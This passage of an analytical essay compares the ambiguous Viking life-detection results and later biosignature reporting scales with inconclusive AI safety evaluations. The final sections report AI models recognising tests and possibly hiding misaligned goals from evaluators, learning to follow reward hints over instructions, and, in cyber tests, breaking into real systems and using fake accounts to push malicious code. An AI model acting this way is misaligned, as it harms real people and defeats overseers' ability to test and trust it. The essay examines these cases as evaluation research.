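Several oxidants may have acted together. In *Radiation-Driven Formation of Reactive Oxygen Species in Oxychlorine-Containing Mars Surface Analogues*, Georgiou, Zisimopoulos and colleagues (2017) irradiated a mixture of salts like those at the Phoenix site. The mixture produced superoxide, hydrogen peroxide and 150 times as much hydroxyl, a very reactive fragment of water, as magnesium perchlorate alone. It produced just as much hydroxyl when the perchlorate was left out. The researchers suggest only that such compounds contributed to the Viking signals. A mixture like this is realistic, but with enough ingredients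 it could fit almost any result, so testing this explanation requires independent measurements of the soil.

NASA's *Perchlorate Radiolysis on Mars* summarises Quinn's study as suggesting that the landers found evidence of perchlorate salts, "not evidence of life". This is another over-reading, because the experiment showed only that irradiated perchlorate could have produced much of the signal.

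### The case for life

Steven Benner, a chemist who runs the Foundation for Applied Molecular Evolution, argues that Viking more likely than not found life. He and his colleagues sent *Science* a letter about the chloromethane in October 2025 and made a fuller case in *Astrobiology* soon afterwards.

In their view, all three biology experiments gave results that counted as positive under their original designs, and scientists dismissed those results because they had misread a GC-MS result. Benner told David that this misreading was "100% of the grounds" for the dismissal. It was certainly the most influential ground. McKay recalls in Drake (2026), *Has NASA already found life on Mars?*, that the missing organic matter led everybody, himself included, to think life was out of the question. But Ben Clark, a member of the Viking science team, reminded David of another ground, which was that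 the soil did not respond to a second dose of nutrient. Gas Exchange is also a doubtful positive, because soil heated to 145 °C for three and a half hours still released about half as much oxygen as unheated soil.

Benner and colleagues then describe a kind of microbe that could have produced all the signals. By day it would use light, or another source of energy, to build organic matter and make oxygen:

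CO₂ + H₂O + energy → CH₂O + O₂

Here CH₂O stands for any carbohydrate. Oxygen is about ten thousand times scarcer in Martian air than in ours, so the microbe would store the oxygen it made. It would then use that oxygen to burn its food when the air grew damp at dawn. Under this hypothesis, which Benner and colleagues call BARSOOM, Pyrolytic Release detected the microbes building organic matter, Labeled Release detected them burning it, and Gas Exchange released their stored oxygen.

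The hypothesis connects three results that chemists have usually explained separately. But Benner and colleagues devised it to fit existing data, as McKay and colleagues did with hypochlorite in the hopper, and they don't identify any known microbe that stores oxygen this way. They present it as the start of a debate that should have taken place in 1976, and they mention two possible objections themselves, Quinn's work on hypochlorite and the false positives that ultraviolet light can cause.

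McKay and colleagues reply that a chemical known to be on Mars accounts for most of the results, so there is no need to suppose life. They stress that known organisms need a water activity of at least about 0.6 (pure water is 1), and that this limit has hardly changed in fifty years. Benner and colleagues answer that organisms adapted to Martian brines might have evolved proteins with different building blocks. That is possible, but McKay and colleagues think an explanation based on unfamiliar biology needs especially strong evidence. They also insist that a chemical explanation for Viking's results doesn't show that Mars is lifeless, and they want future missions to look for living organisms in salt deposits and polar ice.

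Most scientists still think chemistry explains the Viking results. Lasne (2016) calls the absence of biological activity the most widely accepted conclusion, and Drake writes that Benner's peers find his views on Viking controversial "to say the least". The disagreement is partly about which explanation to start from. Christopher House, an astrobiologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Drake that researchers will "bend over backward" to call a finding non-biological, and that they should examine biological and non-biological explanations equally rigorously.

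### A second look at Pyrolytic Release

Benner's best evidence comes from the Pyrolytic Release experiment, in which the soil seemed to build organic matter rather than break it down. The oxidant explanations mostly do not cover this experiment. McKay told Drake that if Benner's assumptions are right, his argument is important and not easy to dismiss.

In October 2026 Spacek and colleagues, including Benner, published their reanalysis of the data, which first considered the effect of perchlorate. This instrument also heated its soil, to about 635 °C, so perchlorate could have burned newly made organic matter to carbon dioxide. The gas would have passed through the trap and added to Peak 1, and Peak 2 would have understated how much organic matter the soil had made. The experiment's designers had seen this happen before launch with soil from the Atacama desert that was about 13 per cent nitrate.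 Nobody knows how large the effect was on Mars, because nobody has run the whole procedure with perchlorate.

Benner and colleagues had suggested earlier that Peak 1 might have come from burned organic matter, which would mean about a hundred times as much carbon had gone into organic matter. Results in the October paper give a good reason to doubt this. Storing the soil and heating it to 175 °C cut Peak 2 by 88 per cent but left Peak 1 almost unchanged, so most of Peak 1 probably didn't come from the same heat-sensitive source as Peak 2. Benner also told David that Viking found roughly 1,000 cells per gram. That figure appears to come from comparing the carbon in Peak 2 with the carbon in *E. coli*, but Spacek and colleagues warn in the October paper that this comparison can't give a population unless we know how fast the organisms lived.

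The main chemical alternative to a biological explanation dates from 1979. Hubbard, who had helped to develop the experiment, tested lifeless minerals in equipment much like the flight instrument, and several iron oxides and iron-rich clays gave a Peak 2 signal. One of them, magnetite, gave a slightly stronger signal in the dark than in the light. Lifeless material can therefore produce a positive result, but none of Hubbard's minerals reproduced the whole Martian pattern. After three hours at 170 °C, his imitation Martian soil kept 72.5 per cent of its response, while the soil on Mars kept about 12 per cent after treatment at 175 °C.

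Hubbard's imitation soil was also 77 per cent clay, whereas Curiosity later found mostly basalt-like minerals and glassy material in the windblown soil it analysed. Hubbard had least confidence in this choice of soil. But no instrument has identified the minerals at the Viking sites, so the soil there could still contain clay.

Spacek and colleagues also suggest a new chemical route, in which the reaction used hydrogen from the Martian air. They calculate that the chamber held about 20 trillionths of a mole of hydrogen. Making simple organic matter takes one molecule of hydrogen for each molecule of carbon monoxide, or two for each of carbon dioxide. Producing the largest signal would have needed about 10 trillionths of a mole of hydrogen with carbon monoxide, or 60 with carbon dioxide, so there was enough only for the carbon monoxide reaction. Some Antarctic soil microbes live on trace gases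 in a similar way. A mineral might conceivably drive the same reaction, but nobody has found one that does.

Horowitz argued that Martian microbes could not have survived about 90 °C. Spacek and colleagues reply that 90 per cent of dried *Bacillus subtilis* spores survived an hour at that temperature in one study, and that a few hardy spores might survive even three hours at 175 °C. This is a fair answer to Horowitz, but it also weakens their own case, because the loss of a signal after heating can't count as evidence for life if its persistence doesn't count as evidence against it.

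They conclude that the data don't prove there is life on Mars but do shift the burden of proof to those who favour chemistry. If scientists must exclude every unknown chemical reaction before they accept biology, they argue, they will never accept it. They would rather compare the available explanations and prefer the best. They are right that a bare appeal to unknown chemistry explains nothing. But the best available explanation can still be poor when researchers know little about the soil, and for thirty years nobody's list of explanations for the missing organics included perchlorate. (Spacek also has a commercial interest, which he discloses: he owns most of a company connected with the low-cost Mars probes that the paper recommends.)

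### The leaking counter and the missing records

The Viking team discovered the slow leak in the second lander's radiation counter during the first Utopia run, and Horowitz and his colleagues mentioned it in a 1976 interim paper. They also added one-minute readings of Peak 2 to the usual sixteen-minute ones, to protect the data if the leak got worse. Cooley wrote in a 1977 engineering report that the leak had not changed significantly during the primary mission and that the team had corrected for it. Cooley judged the results valid but had less confidence in the absolute amounts.

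The 1977 paper that brought all the runs together did not discuss the leak in the three usable Utopia runs, or the corrections. Two of those three runs were the only ones of the nine to show no signal, so someone who read only that paper would take them as good evidence that some Martian soils gave none, though they may have been false negatives. The team had already published the fault, so there is no sign that it was hiding the problem.

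Spacek and colleagues could not reconstruct the corrections, because the published descriptions also lack the equations and the leak rates for individual runs. A 1979 account in *The New Yorker* describes the leak speeding up around the second run, which is hard to reconcile with Cooley's report.

Other parts of Viking's record have been much more useful to later scientists. Biemann's team reported the chlorine compounds and their amounts, even though it thought they came from Earth, along with the empty-oven tests that count against simple contamination. If the team had left out the apparent contaminants, Navarro-González would have had nothing to compare with the Chilean soil. Guzman found chlorobenzene in the surviving GC-MS data four decades later. Horowitz's paper gave both peaks for every usable run and the soil's history, so Spacek and colleagues could check Benner's idea about Peak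 1 against the heated sample.

Researchers may still fill some of the gaps. Spacek and colleagues are trying to obtain the original data, and they want to rebuild the instrument and run it with deliberate leaks to see how much signal would have been lost. Rachel Tillman, who founded a nonprofit that preserves Viking material, told David that its archives cover failed tests as well as successful ones. But no archive can show how much perchlorate or which minerals the soil contained, because the landers never measured them. Another spacecraft would have to go to Chryse or Utopia to do that.

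## What reporting rules did astrobiologists adopt, and do they work?

In 2001 Chyba and Phillips, in *Possible ecosystems and the search for life on Europa*, drew five lessons from Viking for a future lander on Jupiter's moon Europa, which probably has an ocean beneath its ice. If the lander has room, it should carry experiments based on contrasting definitions of life. Viking's biology instrument was based on the idea that living things metabolise, and the GC-MS was in effect based on the idea that they consist of organic molecules. If only one experiment fits, it should probably look for life's chemistry. Scientists should learn the geology and chemistry of a site before or while testing it for life. Each experiment should return something useful even if it finds no life. Finally, planners should accept that exploration often can't be done as hypothesis testing.

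The advice about chemistry and geology matches Klein's conclusion, and Chyba and Phillips believed that NASA would have flown different biology experiments if it had known about the oxidants. The advice to prefer a chemical search now looks weaker, because Phoenix's discovery of perchlorate seven years later showed how easily Martian soil could have distorted the GC-MS results.

These lessons are mostly about what to fly and hardly cover what to tell people afterwards. Astrobiologists didn't seriously take up that question until 2021, when they were arguing over a claim about Venus.

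### Seven levels of confidence

James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, thought the trouble began with treating a mission as a failure unless it found life. In *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021) proposed the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale, on which a claim moves up through seven levels. They borrowed the idea from NASA's nine-step scale for the readiness of new technology and from the Torino scale, which rates the danger from approaching asteroids. They offered CoLD as a draft for others to change or replace.

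Green and colleagues don't place Viking on their scale. The last column of this table is one way to do it for Labeled Release.

| Level | What investigators must show | Labeled Release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A signal that life is known to produce | Yes. Fresh soil gave off gas much as living soil does |
| 2 | The signal is not contamination | Probably. It weakened when soil sat in the hopper, which points to the soil as its source |
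| 3 | Life could produce this signal in this environment | Arguable. Microbes from Antarctic rock gave a similar signal, but Martian soil may be too dry for any known organism |
| 4 | All known non-biological sources are implausible there | No. Oxidants remain plausible |
| 5 | A second, independent signal of life | Disputed. Pyrolytic Release is the candidate |
| 6 | Later observations rule out the alternatives that scientists proposed after the announcement | No |
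| 7 | Independent follow-up finds behaviour that the biological explanation predicted | Nobody has tried. No later mission has tested for metabolism |

Level 4 deals with rival explanations that scientists already know about when they announce a result, and Level 6 deals with those that critics devise in response. Level 7 might need a separate mission.

The scale comes with three principles: a result at any level is valuable, a result may stall or move down as scientists examine it, and reaching the top levels requires help from scientists outside the original team. Green and colleagues also say that any report should cover measurement quality, contamination from Earth, non-biological sources, how well a biological explanation fits the environment, and independent support. They want reports to state what the measurements cannot determine as well as what they can.

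Green and colleagues use ALH84001, the Martian meteorite behind the 1996 claim of ancient microbes, as their worked example, and suggest that the evidence reached Level 3. The claim has since lost most of its support, but the argument over it taught the field a lot about what signs of life look like. If the only options were "life" and "not life", the episode would look like just a corrected mistake.

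### Where Viking stalls

On a generous reading, Labeled Release reaches Level 3 but does not meet Level 4. That is a fair description of the result today, though it might not have been how anyone described it at the time.

Level 4 covers only known non-biological sources, which the Viking planners expected their heat control to expose. When the heated soil did not release gas rapidly, someone applying the scale could reasonably have declared Level 4 passed. The early Pyrolytic Release signal, which also fell after heating, could then have counted as the independent evidence for Level 5. So Viking's result might have been rated Level 5 in September 1976 and dropped to Level 3 over the following years.

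A more cautious scorer would never have gone above Level 3, because the oxygen from the Gas Exchange experiment had already suggested that the soil was chemically reactive. Klein and Levin would have disagreed about this score, as they did about the word "positive". The Conversation's *How to prove you've discovered alien life* similarly objects that Level 4 means little until scientists have thoroughly explored the possible explanations.

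The scale also has no place for the GC-MS result. A level can register a second signal in favour of life, but none of the seven records whether a different instrument found evidence against it.

### Five questions instead of a ladder

NASA's chief scientist also called for a workshop, which 125 people joined online in July 2021. Their *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* cites the decades of argument over Labeled Release as proof that the field needed an agreed way to assess claims. It offers five questions:

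1. Is the signal authentic, or did the instrument or the analysis create it?
2. Have the investigators identified it correctly, or could it be contamination or some other phenomenon?
3. Could a non-biological process have produced it?
4. Is life likely to produce such a signal in this environment?
5. Do independent lines of evidence support a biological or a non-biological explanation?

The participants wanted high confidence on questions 1 and 2 before many scientists from other fields spent time on the rest. The order is otherwise flexible. They also expected some answers to lower confidence in a claim.

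This suits Viking better than the ladder does. Question 5 covers evidence for and against life, so investigators could include the missing organic matter. Under the guidance on question 3, they should also consider how well scientists have explored non-biological explanations, and should not dismiss those explanations where that work is thin. In 1976, scientists had barely begun that work for Martian soil. Under question 4, life is a hypothesis that needs its own support, even when chemists have no other explanation.

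Someone reporting Labeled Release this way could say that the gas was real and came from the soil, that an oxidant might have produced it, that nobody had studied the soil's chemistry well enough to know whether one had, and that the other instruments gave conflicting evidence. This is longer than "Level 3", but readers learn what the argument is about.

Workshop members discussed using numbers, colours or a three-step scale to turn the answers into a single rating, but did not settle on a method. They also suggested that scientists have claims checked by others before announcing them. NASA asked the National Academies for a review, and the resulting *Independent Review of the Community Report* (2022) found the five questions clear and valuable but cautioned against a formal verification process. The chapter *Relationship to the Scientific Process* (2022) argues that such a process could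 create gatekeepers and favour familiar methods, and that long, open disagreement is a normal part of science.

In *Communication of a Life Detection Result* (2022), the committee also warned that a claim could stay at the same early stage for years while scientists made real progress on it. The public might tire of such claims, and that fatigue could also affect how people view searches that find nothing. The committee wanted a finer scale and better training for scientists who talk to the press. It also criticised NASA's policy of not giving journalists its releases a few days early, which leaves them little time to ask about the caveats. Reporters covering Viking had the same difficulty because they heard results almost as they came in.

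Journalists and online content creators joined scientists at a follow-up workshop in early 2024. According to *Communicating Discoveries in the Search for Life in the Universe* (2025), the workshop's main themes were communicating uncertainty, reaching consensus and building trust.

### Phosphine on Venus

When NASA called for standards, scientists were already disputing a 2020 report by Greaves and colleagues of phosphine in the clouds of Venus. On Earth this gas, a phosphorus atom with three hydrogens, comes only from industry and from places without oxygen, such as marshes and sludge. *Venus, Phosphine and the Possibility of Life* (Clements, 2023) explains that ordinary chemistry produces phosphine in Jupiter's hot, hydrogen-rich interior, but that its presence would be hard to explain in an oxidised atmosphere like that of Venus. The surface of Venus is at about 460 °C. About 55 kilometres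 up, the temperature and pressure are close to Earth's, but the clouds there are largely sulphuric acid.

Greaves and colleagues did not say they had found life. The Planetary Society's *Did Scientists Just Find Life on Venus* reported that they calculated that lightning, meteorites and sunlight could produce far too little phosphine to explain the signal, and acknowledged that an unknown molecule might be mimicking it. A columnist for Smithsonian magazine thought they had phrased their conclusions very carefully, offering biology as one possibility.

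Some readers came away with a stronger claim. *Astronomical Anomalies* (2023) discusses the episode under the heading "There is Life in Venus Atmosphere" and says the team concluded that phosphine was "strong evidence for life". The Smithsonian columnist admitted being excited by the news, allowed that some scientists and reporters may have got carried away, and asked whether that was so bad. Many people at NASA apparently thought it was bad. Quanta Magazine's *Doubts Grow About the Biosignature Approach to Alien Hunting* (2024) reports a related worry among researchers that repeated swings in expert opinion could undermine public trust in science.

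Assessments of the reported phosphine on Venus varied widely. Several groups reanalysed the original data and questioned whether there was a significant signal at all. Others attributed the signal to sulphur dioxide, a common gas on Venus that absorbs at nearly the same frequency. The discoverers disputed that explanation. Other researchers proposed ways phosphine could form without life. Everyone had accepted Viking's signal and argued about its cause, whereas the Venus dispute was also about whether the signal was real.

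This makes the claim hard to place on the CoLD scale. Arthur and colleagues judge that later observations support the presence of phosphine, so they cautiously place the claim past Level 2. It meets Level 3 easily, because that level requires only that life could make the gas there, however improbable that life may be. They think the survey of other sources arguably gets it past Level 4. Someone who attributed the signal to sulphur dioxide would leave the claim at Level 1.

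Arthur and colleagues also say that an unknown non-biological source may be a more plausible explanation than life. The claim ranks above both Viking and the Martian meteorite in these placements, even though its scorers doubt it.

### The spotted rock at Cheyava Falls

NASA already had the scale when it made its next big announcement, about a rock on Mars. In July 2024 the Perseverance rover found the metre-long rock, nicknamed Cheyava Falls, in an ancient river valley. The rock is a mudstone that contains organic carbon, and it has pale spots with dark rims that contain two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite. The minerals seem to have formed when electrons passed between the organic matter and the sediment, and microbes on Earth get energy from such reactions.

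The Viking biologists had a day to prepare their first announcement, while the Perseverance team had about a year before its paper appeared in *Nature* on September 10, 2025. NASA JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) calls the spots a "potential biosignature" and immediately defines the term as something that might have a biological origin but needs more study before anyone can conclude whether life was present. It also says that the minerals could have formed without life through prolonged heat or acidic conditions, though the rocks show no sign of either. Organic compounds might also have driven the reaction that formed them at low temperatures, but nobody knows whether the ones in this rock could.

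Katie Stack Morgan, the mission's project scientist, said the paper's findings made non-biological explanations less likely but "we cannot rule them out". As EarthSky noted, the paper concludes that scientists will need to analyse the rover's sample on Earth to determine where the minerals came from. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* likewise urges scientists to evaluate the non-biological reactions before inferring anything about life.

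NASA included a diagram of the CoLD scale in its release but didn't say where the rock belongs on it. IFLScience's *Exciting Martian Mudstone Has Features That Might Be Considered Biosignatures* put it at Level 1. There is a case for Level 3. In 2021, Green and colleagues predicted that the rover's own instruments could take a find in this crater no further than that, and that samples brought back to Earth might reach Level 6 or higher. Their Level 3 forecast has held up well, since the unanswered question about organic compounds is the kind that keeps a claim below Level 4.

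NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, was less careful than its scientists. In the same release, he called the find "the closest we have ever come to discovering life on Mars". At the press conference, according to The Washington Times (2025), he said the scientists had told him "we can't find another explanation". But NASA's release that day included another explanation, and its project scientist had declined to rule such explanations out.

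The headlines repeated the superlatives. Astronomy ran *NASA announces strongest evidence yet for ancient life on Mars* (2025), adding below the headline that the claim was "far from proven". National Geographic ran *This is the best evidence yet for ancient life on Mars* (Landau, 2025). Both headlines are defensible, because the best evidence so far can still be weak. But most readers can't judge how weak it is, because they don't know how good the earlier evidence was.

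The scientists' wording was a clear improvement on 1976. They used a term that doesn't sound like a verdict, explained it, and listed the rival explanations next to the finding. A senior official still went further when he spoke publicly. A stated level might have given reporters something to compare with his remark.

### Lessons from comparing Viking with Venus

Bibas and Vidal (2026) compare the Viking and Venus claims in *Managing Uncertainty in Life Detection*. They recommend open science, constructive follow-up, awareness of cognitive biases, and careful framing that does not present an initial detection as a final conclusion. They consider it more important to build transparent ways of checking a claim than to eliminate uncertainty, and say these checks protect scientists' credibility as the evidence changes. Their earlier study, *Responsible Discovery in Astrobiology* (Bibas and Vidal,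 2025), also covers the Martian "canals" of 1877 and a suspicious radio signal from 2020.

The later uses of Viking's records, and the gaps in them, support the advice about openness. Follow-up is harder to prescribe. Bibas and Vidal note that the Venus claim led to long-term monitoring and renewed plans for exploration, whereas Mars research after Viking turned to whether the planet was habitable. Cost must explain part of the difference, because astronomers can point another telescope at Venus, but checking the Labeled Release result requires sending another lander to Mars.

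The advice on framing is sound for the first announcement, but it would have done less to counter the belief that Viking had shown Mars to be lifeless, which became common through later summaries.

### What the levels leave out

Readers can easily mistake a level on the scale for a probability of life. Arthur and colleagues see a particular danger at Level 2, where astronomers who are 99 per cent sure that a gas is present may report that figure and a reader may take it as a 99 per cent chance of life. The level number can also mislead, since "Level 3 of 7" looks like a chance of a bit less than half, and most scientists would give the meteorite's microbes much worse odds.

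Arthur and colleagues translate the levels into probability theory, which makes the gap easier to see. In their version a claim passes Level 4 if

P(signal and no life) < α

where α is some small threshold that they leave open. Suppose, with invented figures, that one Venus-like planet in 10,000 has life in its clouds, that 90 per cent of the living planets show phosphine, and that 1 per cent of the lifeless ones do too. Among a million such planets, 90 living and 9,999 lifeless ones would show the gas. The probability of a signal without life is about 1 per cent, so the claim passes with a threshold of 5 per cent. But the chance that a planet with phosphine has life is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9 per cent.

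Green and colleagues partly anticipated this. They say scientists may need statistical methods to decide how confidently a claim meets each level, and they ask whether a one-dimensional scale is enough.

A ladder also works best when evidence accumulates in one direction. Green and colleagues reply that claims can move down as well as up. But a claim that drops to Level 3 because later evidence conflicted with it looks the same as a new claim that nobody has followed up. Viking and Cheyava Falls could both be at Level 3, though scientists have argued about the Viking results for fifty years and have only begun to debate Cheyava Falls. The verbal scale that Vickers and colleagues prefer separates such cases better because it also reflects how far experts agree.

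The most recent criticism, from Inge Loes ten Kate and colleagues in *Nature Astronomy* in 2026, is that astrobiologists guard against false positives but neglect false negatives. In Utrecht University's *Missed opportunities in the search for extraterrestrial life*, she explains that traces of life may not survive, instruments may be unable to detect them, and a planet may absorb a gas as fast as organisms make it. If scientists overlook life, they may stop exploring the places where it exists, and governments may allow mining that destroys it. She wants researchers to establish before a mission flies what it could miss, using laboratory work, modelling and fieldwork.

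*The Hidden Presence* (Marié, 2026) describes the error of concluding that life is absent when it may be present. Many people made that error with Viking's GC-MS result. The CoLD scale would not have helped, because a claim needs a signal to reach even Level 1. A null result gets no level, and its report carries no standard warning about what the instrument might have missed.

Arthur and colleagues defend the emphasis on false positives, but only for planets around other stars. There are so many of these planets that it is acceptable to miss most of the inhabited ones until astronomers have found one convincing case. Within the solar system, they say, scientists should be extremely thorough about avoiding false negatives, so they agree with ten Kate about Mars. Green and colleagues distinguish measurements that avoid false positives from those that avoid false negatives, and want scientists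 to classify them before a mission flies, but they did not build this distinction into the seven levels.

### Do the scales change how people read a claim?

NASA reported in 2021 that Green and colleagues hoped scientists would state a level in their papers and journalists would use it to set expectations. There is very little evidence on whether this works. Neither Green and colleagues nor the National Academies committee cites an experiment comparing readers who saw a claim with a level to readers who saw the same claim without one.

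The committee instead cites the Torino scale as a precedent. It says the press regularly uses the scale to show that asteroids that first seemed risky turned out to be safe, and it supports this with one newspaper story about one asteroid. Green and colleagues are less sure of the precedent. They point out that impacts are so rare that nobody has been able to use the scale as intended, and that its designers had to revise the wording to make the levels clearer to the public.

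The field has also made little use of its own scale. The committee noted in 2022 that few had adopted it, and three years later NASA illustrated its biggest Martian announcement in decades with the scale but didn't say which level the finding had reached. IFLScience did tell its readers that the rock was on the first step and described the six above it, as Green and colleagues had intended. A fairly cheap survey could find out whether those readers came away with a more accurate idea of the evidence than Duffy's audience did.

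## Which AI evaluations end the way Viking did?

Many AI evaluations give clear results. They are less conclusive when evaluators test for a hidden property, or when too few people succeed at a task for the count to settle much. Four recent cases concern concealed goals, help with dangerous biology, shortcuts a model takes without mentioning them, and consciousness. Only the one about shortcuts produced a reasonably firm answer.

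### Concealed goals in the Claude models

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had by mid-July. One danger the report considers is misalignment, meaning that a model has aims or habits its developers didn't intend. The report calls the worst form "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", which is roughly a seriously harmful aim that operates in most situations and that nobody has noticed. This makes it a hidden property almost by definition. Anthropic judges it "very unlikely".

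Four narrower claims support that judgement. Anthropic considers such misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, and somewhat unlikely given what it has learned from deliberately adversarial training. It also thinks the training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment, and that the misalignment is unlikely given its alignment assessment, which tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour. None of the four is as strong as "very unlikely", but several modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each divided the odds of misalignment by three, all four would divide them by 81. But if a model could hide its aims from the alignment assessment, and earlier models had passed similar tests in the same way, their good record would add little to the new result. Similarly, a single oxidant could have produced misleading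 results in two of Viking's instruments.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

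These judgements fit together because the risk has two factors:

risk of catastrophe = P(harmful aim) × P(catastrophe | harmful aim)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's capabilities are so limited that it would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe even if it had a harmful aim. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it has such an aim, the risk of catastrophe is 1 in a million. If there is a 50 per cent chance, the risk is 1 in 20,000. A reviewer might consider both figures low, and so could agree that the risk is low with very little idea whether the model has a harmful aim. That agreement is also unlikely to last, because the next model will probably be more capable.

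The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

### When a model recognises the test

The main rival explanation for good behaviour in an alignment test is evaluation awareness, where the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

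In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic reported that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated audit. Researchers also suppressed patterns inside the model that they associated with thinking a situation was fake, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. This is a useful control because it changes the model's apparent belief about the test without changing the test.

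Whether 13 per cent is a lot depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model with a concealed goal never misbehaves in tests it recognises, but misbehaves in one in five of the others. The table shows the chance of catching it at least once in 100 independent tests.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of catching it in 100 tests |
|---|---|
| 13% | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 87% |
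| 99% | 18% |

A recognition rate of 13 per cent would therefore do almost no harm if the model recognised tests at random. But the Sonnet figure counts only the suspicions the model stated, and it may not have stated them all. The tests most likely to expose a concealed goal are also often the most contrived, because they have to give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. A model could recognise nearly all of these tests while missing most ordinary ones.

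The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of the model. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Declining to give an assessment was an unusually plain way to report an inconclusive result, but it also left readers without any estimate from people who had studied the model.

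In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the same model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use provides a different kind of evidence, because users were giving the model real work, but it can't reveal a goal that the model would act on only in rare circumstances.

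Counting how often a model mentions a test doesn't reveal why it does it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that wrote more about alignment tests over the course of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, here to improve its capabilities. The researchers first guessed that the model wanted to know whether a scenario was real or whether someone was checking its alignment. It often identified the tests correctly, but neither question seemed especially important to it. In their small test environment, training instead made the model more inclined to follow hints about what would earn a reward, even over direct instructions. A model that talks about being tested might therefore want to deceive its evaluators, or it might only have learned to look for whatever is being scored.

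### Misbehaviour with more than one explanation

Some tests do produce a signal of misaligned goals. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one incident the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

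Anthropic and the institute agree that this happened and that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have had better training, or they might have been better at noticing the evaluation. Both explanations predict the same improvement in the test but very different behaviour outside it. This is probably the closest parallel in current AI testing to the Labeled Release dispute, since both sides accept the results and argue about their cause.

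Four other incidents had an obvious innocent explanation. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real systems. They may have believed what they were told. A letter from Anthropic to Congress, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among criticisms of the company, attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back. Its longer investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Like people who said that peroxide had disproved life on Mars, the letter mistakenly treated a possible innocent cause as though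 it ruled out the other one.

The investigation also offers a rare chance to estimate how well a search works. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts in which a fourth turned up later. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found all four again and nothing else as serious. A search that detects a serious incident only 47 per cent of the time would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result doesn't rule out, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the wider search misses half of such incidents. The result may also overstate how well the search works, because an automated scan had already found three of the four, and those may have been easier than average to spot.

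### A biology trial with nine successes

The Viking biologists worried about a signal they couldn't interpret. Researchers studying whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology had a simpler problem: hardly anyone in their trial succeeded.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model how someone might make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome, which they registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't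 know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6 per cent, that interval gives a completion rate with AI of between about 1.6 and 17 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with AI seriously hindering people, making no difference, or more than doubling the number who succeed.

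"No significant difference" means that a gap this size could easily have arisen by chance if AI had no effect. It doesn't show how large an effect the trial could have missed. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

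We can turn the figure for a doubling into a likelihood ratio. If AI doubles the odds, the trial finds no significant difference 64 per cent of the time. If AI has no effect, a test with the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate finds none about 95 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.64 / 0.95, or about 0.67. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at about 40 per cent. The exact counts, four against five, lower it to about 30 per cent. So the trial is some evidence against a doubling of the odds, but not nearly enough to dismiss it.

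Other results from the trial lean towards a modest benefit:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant.
- People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
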